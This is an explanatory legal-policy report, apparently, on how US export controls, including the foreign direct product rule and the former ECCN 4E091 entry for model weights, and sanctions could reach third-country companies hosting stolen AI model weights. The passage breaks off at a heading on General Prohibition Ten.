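# The foreign direct product rule and secondary sanctions as tools against third-country hosts of stolen AI models

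## How US law reaches a company in another country

The United States applies its export controls and economic sanctions to many foreign companies outside its territory. Export controls restrict where sensitive goods, software and technology may go and who may use them. Sanctions restrict dealings with particular people, companies, governments or whole countries. In recent years, US agencies have used one or the other against an Australian freight company, a Latvian bank, several Russian airlines and the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. A newer question is what US authorities could do about a foreign company that runs a stolen copy of an advanced AI model.

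In the case considered here, hackers working for a foreign government break into a US developer's network and copy the file that contains its best model. A hosting company in another country, which took no part in the break-in, puts the file on its servers and sells access. This company is called a third-country host because it is outside both the United States and the state that stole the model. It may have no American office or staff, and its own country's law may not forbid what it does. US agencies have four possible ways to reach it. Three depend on a connection to the United States: a US person takes part in the business, the host uses an item that falls under US export rules, or a payment passes through the United States. Where no such connection exists, the US government may threaten to cut the host off from American banks and markets.

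### What the thief has and what the host supplies

Training an AI model means adjusting a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model does its job well. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on how developers should release advanced models, describes weights as the numerical parameters that define a model's behaviour and capture what it has learned. They are stored as one or more files. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) lists what else an operator needs to use them: the tokenizer (the component that cuts text into the units the model reads), a description of the model's architecture, and code to run it. A thief would have to take or rebuild these too, though they are small next to the weights.

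Copying a model's files leaves the original in place, so the developer may not notice the theft. Each copy performs as well as the original. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that weights developers publish on purpose cannot be recalled. A thief may well prefer to keep a stolen copy private, but if it spreads to several servers, it cannot be recalled either, because seizing one server removes only the copy stored there.

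Inference means running a trained model to answer a user's request. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), which draws on Stanford University's 2025 AI Index Report, the cost of inference at the level of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Small models now run on ordinary servers, but a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its day, still needs many high-performance chips working together. A thief who lacks those chips therefore has a reason to look for a host.

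Companies that own such chips often rent them out over the internet. The law firm WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), describes this "remote access" as the use of chips in another company's data center without any transfer of the hardware, software or technology to the customer. The host in the opening case could therefore hold the file itself and sell answers to the public, or rent servers to the thief, who loads the file and runs the service. A host that only rents out servers may not know what its customer is running on them, and some of the rules below depend on what a company knew.

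### The four connections

**A US person takes part.** The *Tri-Seal Compliance Note* (2024), a warning to foreign companies from the Departments of Commerce, the Treasury and Justice, defines US persons as US citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, everyone inside the United States, and companies incorporated there, including their foreign branches. An American engineer who maintains a foreign host's servers in Southeast Asia is therefore a US person. The host is not, but it may not cause a US person to break sanctions, even if that person does not realise what is happening. A few sanctions programs, such as those on Iran and Cuba, also bind foreign companies that US persons own or control. In 2021 Alfa Laval Middle East, a United Arab Emirates subsidiary of a foreign parent, paid $415,695 to settle with the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the Treasury office that runs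 sanctions. It had conspired with firms in Dubai and Iran to falsely name a Dubai company as the buyer of tank-cleaning equipment, which caused a US manufacturer to export the equipment to Iran.

The rule applies to online platforms as well. Binance, the cryptocurrency exchange, knew that its system would match American users with users in sanctioned countries and did not prevent it. Users in the United States and Iran made nearly $900 million of trades with each other over four years, and in 2023 Binance agreed to pay OFAC $968.6 million and pleaded guilty to criminal charges. The trades were unlawful because of the embargo on Iran. A connection to the United States gives an agency jurisdiction, but a violation also requires a prohibition, and a foreign hacking group does not become a sanctioned party merely by stealing something.

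US law can reach a foreign company that handles an item subject to US export rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs controls on civilian goods and on "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. An item "subject to the EAR," the Export Administration Regulations that BIS administers, remains covered by those rules anywhere in the world. The Departments of Commerce, the Treasury and Justice summarize this principle as "the law follows the goods." If a distributor in the United Arab Emirates receives a controlled American product and sends it on to Iran, that is a reexport to Iran, and the distributor can be liable along with the original exporter.

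Foreign-made goods can also be subject to the EAR, usually when controlled US content makes up more than 25 percent of their value, or more than 10 percent if they are going to Cuba, Iran, North Korea or Syria. On that basis, BIS has acted against Russian airlines for flying European-built Airbus aircraft as well as American ones. The foreign direct product rule also covers some items that contain no American parts, because they were made with US technology, software or equipment.

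A host's chips and servers are likely to be the items that matter most. Congress made it unlawful to store, use, finance or service an item subject to the EAR while knowing that a violation has occurred, or is about to occur, in connection with it (U.S. Code, *§ 4819. Penalties*). A BIS rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, can also require a foreign data center to get a license for chips it already owns once it starts using them to provide large amounts of computing to a company headquartered in China (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026).

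**A payment passes through the United States.** Foreign banks usually make dollar payments through accounts they hold at US banks, called correspondent accounts. Two foreign companies with no American customers can therefore involve a US bank just by paying each other in dollars. The main sanctions statute lets the President regulate or prohibit any payment through a bank subject to US jurisdiction if a foreign country or national has an interest in the payment (U.S. Code).

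Toll Holdings, an Australian freight company, agreed in 2022 to pay $6.1 million over 2,958 payments it sent or received through the US financial system in connection with shipments involving North Korea, Iran and Syria. OFAC treated Toll as having caused US banks to provide services to sanctioned countries and deal with blocked persons. The 2023 Swedbank Latvia case is closer to online services because a customer logged in to the bank's website from an internet address in Crimea, a sanctioned territory, and sent payments through US correspondent banks. The bank paid $3.4 million. A host that charges for access in dollars faces the same risk if a payment involves a sanctioned person or country.

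**Secondary sanctions threaten foreign companies with exclusion from the US economy.** The Washington think tank CNAS (2021) says they target ordinary commerce that has no US nexus, or connection, and that may be legal in the countries where the parties operate. A foreign company must choose between doing business with the United States and doing business with the sanctioned target. It has broken no US prohibition, so it cannot be fined, but it can lose access to American banks, customers and suppliers.

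### Primary and secondary sanctions

Primary sanctions are the ordinary prohibitions, which apply to US persons and to any transaction that touches the United States. They applied to Alfa Laval Middle East because its scheme used an American manufacturer. Secondary sanctions can apply to a foreigner whose business has no link to the US economy, and the sanctions lawyers Rathbone and Egan give trade in North Korean coal as an example in *Coping with the US secondary sanctions tsunami*. A trading company in a third country could therefore face them for buying that coal, even if it paid in a currency other than the dollar and used no American ship, insurer or bank.

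The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Sanctions on Iran* lists the same measures for primary and secondary sanctions, including freezing US assets and forbidding transactions with US persons. The two differ in the conduct that triggers them. Presidents have often threatened secondary sanctions, but the Atlantic Council's *Secondary Sanctions' Implications and the Transatlantic Relationship* (2019) attributes the tool more commonly to Congress, which put it into statutes such as the Countering America's Adversaries Through Sanctions Act of 2017.

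### Rules about items and rules about persons

Export controls apply to particular items, and officials consider what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. A US indictment unsealed in October 2022 concerned a jig grinder, a high-precision machine tool with possible uses in nuclear and defense programs. Prosecutors alleged that a Latvian company posed as the buyer while the defendants planned to send the machine on to Russia without a license. US authorities intercepted it in Latvia. The Latvian company would still have been free to buy uncontrolled machines.

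Sanctions apply to named people and companies, and US persons may not sell goods or services to a company on OFAC's list. In February 2026 the United States sanctioned Matrix LLC, a Russian broker of hacking tools that trades as Operation Zero. The State Department's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates* (2026) traces the case to Peter Williams, an Australian who stole eight "zero-day exploits" (attacks on software flaws that have no fix yet) from his employer, a US defense contractor. King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026) reports that the designations also covered Matrix's owner and an affiliated company in the United Arab Emirates. The affiliate is the nearest parallel in this material to a third-country host, because US officials sanctioned a company outside both the United States and Russia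 in a case that began with the theft of digital secrets.

BIS complicates the division by keeping its own lists of names. The best known is the Entity List, which names foreign parties and requires a license to send them specified items subject to the EAR. A listed company loses access to those items, but the listing does not freeze its assets or close its bank accounts. A listed host might struggle to buy its next generation of chips but could still collect dollar payments from its customers.

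### Agencies, statutes and penalties

Four departments share the work, as the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Economic Sanctions* (2026) describes.

| Department | Main statutes | What it runs | What it can do to a foreign company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce (BIS) | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | Export licensing, the Entity List, the Denied Persons List | Fine it, revoke licenses, bar it from trade in items subject to the EAR |
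| Treasury (mainly OFAC) | International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 and laws on particular targets | Sanctions programs and the list of Specially Designated Nationals (the SDN List) | Fine it, freeze its US assets, forbid US persons to deal with it, restrict its accounts at US banks |
| State | Laws on particular conduct, such as the 2022 trade secrets act behind the Operation Zero case | Visas, arms sales, some sanctions designations | Designate it, refuse visas to its executives |
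| Justice | Criminal provisions of the first two acts | Investigations and prosecutions | Prosecute willful violations, seek forfeiture |

The President can use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) only after declaring a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that originates at least in substantial part abroad. The emergency lapses after a year unless he renews it. The Export Control Reform Act does not require an emergency. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs.

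The two statutes carry similar penalties. For a civil violation, BIS can fine a company up to $374,474 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, according to BIS's *Penalties*. The IEEPA maximum is calculated the same way, but with a fixed amount of $377,700, which OFAC set in January 2025. Both amounts carried over into 2026 because a government shutdown left the White House budget office without the price data for the annual inflation adjustment, as Baker McKenzie reports in *US Inflation Adjustment for Federal Civil Monetary Penalties Nixed for 2026*. For transactions above roughly $190,000, the maximum is twice the transaction's value, so it rises with the size of the hosting contract. OFAC can impose civil fines without showing that the company knew it was doing anything wrong. Criminal cases require willfulness, and a conviction under either act can bring a fine of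 up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. Since April 2024, the government has had ten years to bring a case under IEEPA (U.S. Code, *§ 1705. Penalties*).

A denial order may hurt a company that depends on American hardware more than a fine would. It bars the company from any transaction subject to the EAR and bars other businesses from joining it in one. BIS can issue a temporary denial order, for up to 180 days at a time, without first hearing from the company. In June 2023 it issued one against the Aratos Group, a network of defense-related companies in the Netherlands and Greece, over alleged procurement for Russian intelligence.

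OFAC can put a foreign company on its SDN List even if the company has broken no US law. The grounds for listing include giving a sanctioned person financial, material or technological support. If OFAC listed the thief of a model, it could also list a host that kept selling the thief server time, even if the host had no American staff and took payment in a currency other than the dollar.

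## The foreign direct product rule step by step

Factories in Taiwan make most of the chips that run large AI models. A hosting company in Norway could own thousands of them without ever receiving a shipment from the United States, and BIS could still treat those chips as subject to the EAR.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734* sets out what the EAR covers. It contains the test for US content, called the *de minimis* rule, and the test for US production methods, called the foreign direct product rule (FDPR).

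### Counting US content

The *de minimis* thresholds are the 25 percent and 10 percent shares described earlier. Only "controlled" content counts, meaning parts that would need a license if the seller shipped them to the same destination on their own. If a German company sells a measuring machine for $200,000 and it contains $40,000 of controlled US parts, the share is 20 percent. Under this test, the machine is subject to the EAR if it goes to Iran but not if it goes to India. The seller calculates the share itself and must keep a record of its method.

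BIS has set the *de minimis* threshold at zero for some items. Foreign encryption technology that incorporates controlled US encryption technology is subject to the EAR however small the American part. Since December 2024, the same has been true of certain advanced chipmaking machines that contain a US-origin chip and are going to Macau or a country in Group D:5. That group is the EAR's list of countries under a US arms embargo, which includes China and Russia. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the data center control of November 2026 also has no *de minimis* threshold.

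An AI chip made in Taiwan would often pass the *de minimis* content test, because few of its physical parts come from the United States. The American contribution is mostly design software and factory equipment, and the test does not count the equipment. BIS uses the FDPR to cover chips made with that equipment.

### The tests

The FDPR is a family of rules with a common structure. A foreign-made item becomes subject to the EAR if it meets both a product test and a test of where it is going or who will receive it. The seller then has to work out whether the sale needs a license.

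**The product test.** One of two ways an item can pass this test is by being the "direct product" of listed US technology or software, which means the immediate result of using it. "Technology" covers know-how such as blueprints, process instructions and technical manuals. BIS identifies the relevant technology and software by Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), the code that determines which license rules apply to an item. In 3E001, for example, the 3 stands for electronics and the E for technology. A D in place of the E would stand for software.

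An item also meets the test if it comes from a plant that is itself the direct product of listed US technology or software, or if a "major component" of the plant is. BIS defines a major component as equipment essential to production, including testing equipment, so an inspection tool that never touches the finished chip's circuitry could count. The equipment can be built anywhere. An etching machine that a US company designed in California and assembled in Singapore could therefore count too. The rule sets no minimum percentage, and one essential machine is enough even if the factory has hundreds of others from Japan and the Netherlands.

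Some versions of the FDPR also limit which finished products they cover. The advanced computing version applies only to powerful chips, the computers and components built around them, and some related technology. The version BIS wrote for Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, has no such limit, so it can cover ordinary parts that BIS would otherwise let anyone buy.

The **destination or end-user test** covers particular countries in some versions of the rule and particular buyers in others. Most versions apply only if the seller has "knowledge" of the destination or buyer. The EAR defines knowledge to include awareness that something is highly probable, so a distributor that avoids asking an obvious question can still meet this requirement.

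**The license requirement.** A sale that passes both tests can still be lawful. Section 734.9 of the EAR, which contains the FDPR, states that many transactions in foreign direct products need no license. Whether a sale needs one depends on the item's classification, the destination, the buyer and the intended use. The license requirements are in other parts of the EAR.

A distributor several steps down the supply chain may not know what machines the factory used. BIS has published a model certificate that a supplier can use to confirm that an item would be subject to the EAR if it went to certain destinations or buyers. The certificate is voluntary, and BIS does not consider it sufficient diligence on its own. BIS can also settle the question by informing a company that particular foreign-made items are subject to the EAR and need a license. Officials may do this by telephone if they send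 written notice within two working days.

### One chip, from designer to data center

Suppose a South Korean company designs an AI chip and a factory in Taiwan makes it. Two hosting companies, one Norwegian and one Malaysian, each order a thousand. Neither has any connection to the United States or China.

1. **Classification.** The chip falls under ECCN 3A090, the code for the most powerful AI chips. BIS sorts them mainly by total processing performance (TPP), its measure of a chip's computing power. The advanced computing version of the FDPR covers this code.
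2. **Production.** The designer used American chip-design software, and the factory used American etching and inspection machines. If BIS lists the software, or the technology behind the machines, either is enough to pass the product test.
3. **Destination.** The advanced computing version covers chips going to any location worldwide. Both orders are therefore subject to the EAR.
4. **License.** Malaysia is one of five countries for which BIS introduced a license requirement in November 2026, so the seller needs a license for the Malaysian order. It would not need one if the buyer or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in the United States, provided the seller met certain reporting conditions. Norway's location triggers no requirement. The Norwegian order would still need a license if, for instance, the buyer's ultimate parent had its headquarters in China, or if the buyer were on the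 Entity List.

The Taiwanese factory must also check the chip designer's status. BIS presumes that certain advanced chips are data center chips covered by 3A090 when a factory or packaging company ships them. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), such shipments need a license anywhere in the world unless the designer is "approved" or "authorized". The law firm notes that designers headquartered in Israel cannot qualify as authorized and will face immediate disruption unless they are already approved. The example assumes that the South Korean designer qualifies.

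If the Norwegian company resells its chips to a buyer in Kazakhstan, the sale is a reexport. A sale to another company in Norway is an in-country transfer, which BIS defines as a change of end user or end use within the same foreign country. Either may need a license.

License keys that allow a customer to use hardware or software, or that renew an existing license, carry the same export classification as the product they unlock. If BIS put the Norwegian host on the Entity List, a supplier would need a BIS license to send it new keys for items covered by the listing, even if the original sale had not required one. This gives BIS some influence over equipment the host already has, though a chip that runs without renewals would keep working.

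The FDPR does not depend on what the chips compute, so the Norwegian host would not need a license under these rules merely because it had loaded a stolen model onto them. But its hardware would already be subject to the EAR, so BIS could add restrictions later without first establishing jurisdiction over the chips.

### How the rule grew

The EAR had four foreign direct product rules in February 2022, according to Akin Gump's *US Government Clarifies, Reorganizes and Renames Descriptions of How Foreign-Produced Items* (2022). They had no separate names and were in different parts of the regulations. A rule published in the Federal Register (2022) that month moved them into § 734.9. By April 2026 the section contained thirteen, and BIS removed one of them in November.

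| Version | Introduced | Foreign-made products covered | Destination or buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| National security | Before 2020 | Items BIS controls for national security | Countries of national security concern, and Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria |
| Satellite items; military items (two rules) | Before 2020 | Satellite and military items | Arms-embargoed countries and, for military items, several other groups |
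| Entity List, footnote 1 | 2020 | Any item | Huawei and other parties marked with the footnote |
| Russia and Belarus | February 2022 | Any item on BIS's control list, and further listed goods | Russia, Belarus and occupied Crimea |
| Entity List, footnote 3 | February 2022 | Any item | Marked Russian and Belarusian military and procurement entities |
| Advanced computing | October 2022 | AI chips, related computers, components and technology | Worldwide since January 2025 |
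| Supercomputer | October 2022 | Any item | Supercomputers in China or Macau |
| Entity List, footnote 4 | October 2022 | Any item | Marked parties, mostly in China |
| Iran | 2023 | Electronics, computers and other listed goods | Iran and its government |
| Chipmaking equipment | December 2024 | Specified advanced machines | Macau and Group D:5 |
| Entity List, footnote 5 | December 2024 | A wider range of chipmaking equipment | Marked parties, and advanced chip factories in Macau or Group D:5 |
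| Model weights | January 2025, removed November 2026 | Model weights in ECCN 4E091 | Worldwide |

The national security version covers a foreign company's products if they are made with US technology that the company could receive only after giving a written assurance about where the technology and its products would go. The products must also be sensitive themselves, so this version posed little risk to foreign companies that made everyday goods with American technology.

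In Huawei's case, BIS dropped the requirement that the product be sensitive. The Entity List already barred companies from sending Huawei many items subject to the EAR, but foreign factories could still use American tools to make chips for it if the chips fell outside the EAR. In August 2020 BIS changed the FDPR to cover those chips. It marked Huawei's entries on the Entity List with a footnote, and a foreign-made item now becomes subject to the EAR if the seller knows that Huawei is a party to the transaction or that the item will go into something Huawei produces, buys or orders. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Direct Product Rules* traces the license requirement to the August 2020 rule. The underlying technology also need not be very sensitive, since the rule's list of covered technology includes codes that BIS controls only lightly.

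*Understanding the Foreign Direct Product Rule*, a history by the training company Learn Export Compliance, describes the Huawei rule as unusual because it targeted a specific entity. BIS used the same method again in 2022 with footnote 4, which covers Chinese organizations it linked to advanced computing and weapons of mass destruction.

On February 24, 2022, less than a day after Russian forces invaded Ukraine, BIS announced a foreign direct product rule covering all of Russia. The rule can apply to foreign products made with US technology or software from any category of BIS's control list, and it also covers components that will go into listed equipment made in Russia. A companion rule for military buyers has no limit on the type of product, so it can cover items that are not on the control list. BIS exempted exporters in countries that adopted similar controls, which shaped how allies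 responded.

The October 2022 rules brought AI chips into the FDPR. The advanced computing version covered the chips, and the supercomputer version covered any foreign direct product for building, running or repairing a supercomputer in China or Macau. In October 2023 BIS tried to stop Chinese companies from taking delivery in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that companies could no longer export advanced chips to a third country if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau. The rule did not expressly mention renting out the chips' computing power, and BIS returned to this omission three years later.

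The December 2024 rules moved one step back in the supply chain, from chips to the machines that make them. Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) describes new and expanded controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. The rules also loosened the required connection to the United States, since a machine can pass the product test just by containing a chip from a factory that uses listed American equipment. Nearly every modern machine tool contains chips, and many come from such factories, so the listed types of equipment easily meet the test. Exclusions for certain allied countries narrow these rules more than the product test does.

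### The version that covers AI chips now

The advanced computing version, § 734.9(h), covers AI chips worldwide and remained in place after the changes of November 2026. Its worldwide scope dates from January 2025, when the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a plan to license exports of advanced chips to nearly every country. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* lists the wider destination scope among that rule's changes, along with a new FDPR for model weights.

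In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, but the text remained in the EAR, so exporters were unsure which parts still applied. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally rescinded the rule and its worldwide license requirement in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which also removed the FDPR for model weights. BIS kept the worldwide scope of § 734.9(h) in the same rule, which Morrison Foerster calls a major development.

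The EAR therefore applies to AI chips worldwide but doesn't require a license for every destination, and a seller can ship them to most European countries without one. License requirements based on destination now cover Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 (countries that raise national security, missile or arms-embargo concerns), as well as Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. Holland & Knight also reports a requirement for the United Arab Emirates, except for transactions that involve only certain preapproved entities. If BIS had returned § 734.9(h) to its narrower scope, a foreign-made chip in a Norwegian data center might have been outside the EAR, and the new control on data centers would have had fewer chips to apply to.

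### Enforcement

In the leading penalty case, BIS fined Seagate, the American-run hard drive maker, and its Singapore affiliate $300 million in April 2023 for selling Huawei more than 7.4 million drives without a license. The sales, worth over $1.1 billion, ran from August 2020 to September 2021. BIS called the fine its largest standalone administrative penalty up to that time. Seagate agreed to pay in installments over five years and to undergo audits, and BIS suspended a five-year denial order on condition that the company complied.

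Seagate had argued that its drives were not subject to the EAR. Because the drives were ordinary commercial products, BIS's case depended on the production equipment in Seagate's factories, including testing equipment, and on the breadth of the footnote 1 rule. According to BIS, Seagate's competitors had stopped selling to Huawei because of the FDPR, while Seagate continued. BIS never fined those competitors.

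The settlement was large but only about 14 percent of the maximum penalty, which was twice the value of the sales, or more than $2.2 billion. Seagate was an easy company for US authorities to reach. It had executives, assets and customers in the United States and could not have survived losing access to American suppliers. The case is good evidence that BIS can enforce the factory route against a multinational company, but weaker evidence that it can do so against a small host that sells only to local customers and could close before BIS finished an investigation.

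BIS has also used the FDPR to warn buyers against a product. In May 2025 it issued guidance on Huawei's Ascend 910 series, China's best-known AI chips. National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* reports that BIS presumed these chips were foreign direct products subject to the EAR and that a violation had already occurred in connection with them. Anyone who handled the chips could therefore violate General Prohibition 10, the EAR provision that forbids dealing in items with knowledge of a violation. The article predicted that this would discourage purchases, particularly in countries that want to align with US policy.

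Under the guidance, a third-country data center that used Huawei chips to avoid American ones could still be using items that BIS claims to regulate. But the guidance also suggests a limit to the Huawei rule. If BIS presumes that Huawei's chips depend on American technology and lack the required licenses, it believes Huawei kept getting such chips after 2020. Announcing the presumption is also easier than enforcing it against a data center in a country that does not share the US position, although compliance with local law is no defense under the EAR.

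### The Affiliates Rule

An Entity List entry applies to the company it names. For most of the list's history, a separate subsidiary that BIS had not named could keep buying, even if a listed company owned all of it. A listed company could therefore keep trading through a new or little-known affiliate, although a seller still broke the rules if it knew the goods were going on to the parent.

BIS tried to change this with the Affiliates Rule, published on September 30, 2025. Any entity at least 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by one or more listed companies automatically becomes subject to Entity List restrictions (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* explains that BIS modeled the test on the one OFAC has long used for its own list. The rule adds stakes together, so holdings of 30 percent and 20 percent by two listed companies are enough.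 A listed company that owns 40 percent of an affiliate and appoints most of its directors does not bring it under the rule, although the company's influence may be a reason for extra care. The rule covers only foreign entities.

The Affiliates Rule also extends the FDPR. According to Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026), an affiliate is subject to the strictest requirement that applies to any of its listed owners, even if that owner holds the smaller stake. If a hosting company in a third country had one listed shareholder with 30 percent and another, marked with footnote 4, with 20 percent, the host would inherit footnote 4. Foreign-made servers, switches and storage drives that had been outside the EAR could then become subject to it whenever the host was the buyer.

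Sellers would have to check customers' ownership as well as their names. If a seller knows that a listed party owns part of a customer but cannot find out how much, BIS's guidance requires the seller to resolve the question or apply for a license.

The rule was in force for about six weeks. After a US-China trade agreement in South Korea on October 30, 2025, BIS suspended it from November 10, 2025, to November 9, 2026, while China suspended export restrictions on rare earth minerals. In September 2026 the two governments extended their truce by two months. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) reports that BIS issued a matching extension on November 5 without considering the public comments on the rule. The extension appeared in the Federal Register on November 9, the last day of the original suspension.

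The suspension now lasts through January 10, 2027. BIS has not repealed or amended the requirements, and Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) notes that they will return after that date unless BIS acts again. Because the suspension is part of a trade bargain, its future may depend on rare earths at least as much as on whether listed companies are using subsidiaries to evade controls.

While the suspension lasts, a host owned by listed companies does not inherit their Entity List restrictions. This matters less for AI chips than for other equipment, because BIS already requires a license to supply advanced chips to any company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China, even if no one in the group is listed. The suspension matters more when several listed shareholders each hold a minority stake and the host has no Chinese parent. Such a host could buy advanced chips in Norway without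 a license today, provided BIS had not listed it by name and no other end-use control applied.

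## Model weights as a controlled item and the status of a stolen copy

The EAR can cover a host's chips whatever model runs on them, but the stolen weights file is a separate item with its own legal status. For 22 months the EAR had an entry for such files, ECCN 4E091, but BIS never enforced it and removed it on November 19, 2026. Under the remaining general rules, sending the weights abroad often requires no license, which makes it harder to act against a host that stores them.

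### What ECCN 4E091 covered

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, known as the AI Diffusion Rule, introduced the entry for model weights in January 2025. The E in the entry's code stands for technology, so BIS was treating weights as a kind of technical know-how.

The control applied only to "closed-weight" models, whose developers keep the weights private. Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework* (2025) gives the threshold as 10^26 operations, the arithmetic steps that chips perform during training. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 10^15 operations a second, so 25,000 of them running at full speed would reach the threshold in about 46 days. Real training runs take longer because chips spend part of the time waiting for data.

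BIS left alone open-weight models, which anyone can already download, as Akin's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* (2025) notes.

The license requirement for closed weights above the threshold applied worldwide. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* lists 18 places that received much more favorable treatment, including the United States itself, Norway, Japan, Taiwan and the United Kingdom, but not Malaysia. BIS created a license exception for this group, so a sender that met its conditions did not need an individual license. A US developer could therefore have put its weights in a qualifying company's data center in Norway more easily than in one in Malaysia.

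The matching foreign direct product rule, § 734.9(l), dealt with weights produced outside the United States on controlled chips. An Indian company that trained a sufficiently large model on such chips could have needed a BIS license to send the weights to a partner in Brazil, even if no American had worked on the model. BIS also added a "red flag" (a warning sign that a company must look into) about training models for foreign-owned customers. A US cloud provider that trained a model for one had reason to ask whether the customer would send the finished weights abroad.

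BIS gave companies 120 days, until May 15, 2025, to comply with most of the rule. On May 13 it announced that it would rescind the rule, and Akin Gump reports that Jeffery Kessler, the Commerce under secretary who runs BIS, told enforcement officials not to apply it. Holland & Knight reports that the November 2026 rule deleted both the entry and its FDPR.

The history is weak evidence that BIS rejected a weights control on its merits. Morrison Foerster attributes the decision not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule to a change of administration and to protests from industry, partners and allies over the whole rule, most of which concerned chips. BIS (2026) announced the replacement in a press release that discusses chips and remote access but not weights.

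### Whether a copy stays within US jurisdiction

Under Part 734 of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Export Administration Regulations (EAR), US-origin items, including files, stay subject to the EAR anywhere in the world. If hackers copy a file from a server in California to one in Malaysia, the copy is still of US origin. Jurisdiction does not depend on who holds the copy or whether the owner agreed to the transfer, and it did not depend on ECCN 4E091.

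BIS has the better argument that model weights are an "item" under the EAR. It placed weights in a technology category in 2025, and deleting an entry from the control list does not normally remove the product from the EAR. A host's lawyers could argue otherwise, because the EAR cover goods, software and technology, but not information that falls outside their definition of technology, which is information necessary to develop, produce or use an item. The lawyers could say that weights, though needed to run a model, are just a long list of numbers, and that no entry in the EAR has named them since November.

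US origin is harder to establish when a US developer trains a model in a data center abroad, because the finished weights first exist outside the United States. Section 734.9(l) would probably have brought such weights under the EAR because of the chips used to train them. Without it, BIS would have to show that the weights are of US origin because of the people, code or earlier models involved in making them.

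The thief may also alter the copy. Suppose engineers in China continue training the stolen model, which slightly changes nearly every number in the file, but most of the model's ability still comes from the original. If BIS accepted that the result was foreign-made technology, it would have to apply the *de minimis* test, which would not count weights toward the US share if they need no license for the destination. BIS could argue that light retraining does not turn an American model into a foreign one, but this argument weakens the more the thief retrains the model.

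### What license the weights need

An item that is subject to the EAR but has no entry on the control list is designated EAR99, as are most ordinary consumer goods. Under BIS's *Part 736*, such an item needs a license only where the regulations specifically require one, usually because of the destination, the recipient or the use.

Part 736 contains ten "general prohibitions". General Prohibition Four forbids breaches of denial orders, Five covers forbidden users and uses, and Six covers embargoed places. The table shows how they apply to weights that have no control-list entry of their own.

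| Who receives the weights | License needed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A Norwegian or Malaysian host, with no listed party involved | No | Nothing in the EAR requires one |
| An ordinary company in China | Usually not | The weights are not on the control list |
| A company whose Entity List entry covers all items subject to the EAR | Yes | General Prohibition Five |
| A military intelligence service in China or Russia | Yes | General Prohibition Five |
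| Anyone in North Korea | Yes | General Prohibition Six |
| A company under a denial order | The order forbids the transfer | General Prohibition Four |

Whether the thief needs a license therefore depends on who the thief is. Hackers working for Chinese military intelligence would need one. The EAR's definition of a military-intelligence end user centers on the armed services, so China's Ministry of State Security, a civilian agency, may fall outside it. A private contractor that sells stolen files to any ministry that pays might not need a license until it delivered them to a buyer on the Entity List.

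A thief may also take other files, such as confidential chip-design documents, that fall under their own control-list entries. A license requirement for those documents would not extend to the weights.

BIS can impose a license requirement on a single company through an is-informed letter, and it sent letters to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in June 2026. A letter to a developer would not clearly bind a thief who never received it.

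### Whether the theft is an unlicensed export

The EAR define an export as a shipment or transmission of an item out of the United States in any manner, and the definition does not require the owner's consent. A hacker who sends the weights from California to a server in Malaysia has exported them. If he later sends the file on to Kazakhstan, the transmission meets BIS's definition of a reexport, which covers both goods and files.

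Whether the export was unlawful is a separate matter. Under BIS's *§ 734.15 Release*, any act that causes the release of technology or software "to yourself or another person", including the use of a stolen password, needs authorization to the same extent as an export would. If an EAR99 file could go to the recipient without a license, the hacker's use of the password needs no export license either. He has still broken US laws on computer intrusion and trade secrets, but neither offense violates the EAR.

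Under § 734.19, an employee needs BIS authorization to give a hacker a password or other access information if transferring the model weights would have required authorization and the employee knows that doing so will lead to an unauthorized release.

It can also matter whether weights count as technology or as software. Akin's *BIS Changes EAR Regarding the Provision of Keys to Unlock Object Code* explains that the ordinary definition of "release" covers source code, which programmers can read, but not object code, which machines run. If weights were software, they would look more like object code. The distinction would matter little for a hacker who transmits the file abroad, since the transmission is already an export. It could help a foreign agent who only opened the file inside a developer's office in the United States. BIS has removed the distinction for passwords, since § 734.19 now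 covers both kinds of code.

US prosecutors have treated hacking as an export offense under the separate rules for military items. In 2016 Su Bin, a Chinese businessman, pleaded guilty in California to conspiring with hackers in China to steal data on US military aircraft and export it illegally. The case supports the view that a theft can be an export, but less strongly for AI weights, because military technical data needs a license for nearly every foreign destination and uncontrolled weights do not.

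### General Prohibition Ten and the host

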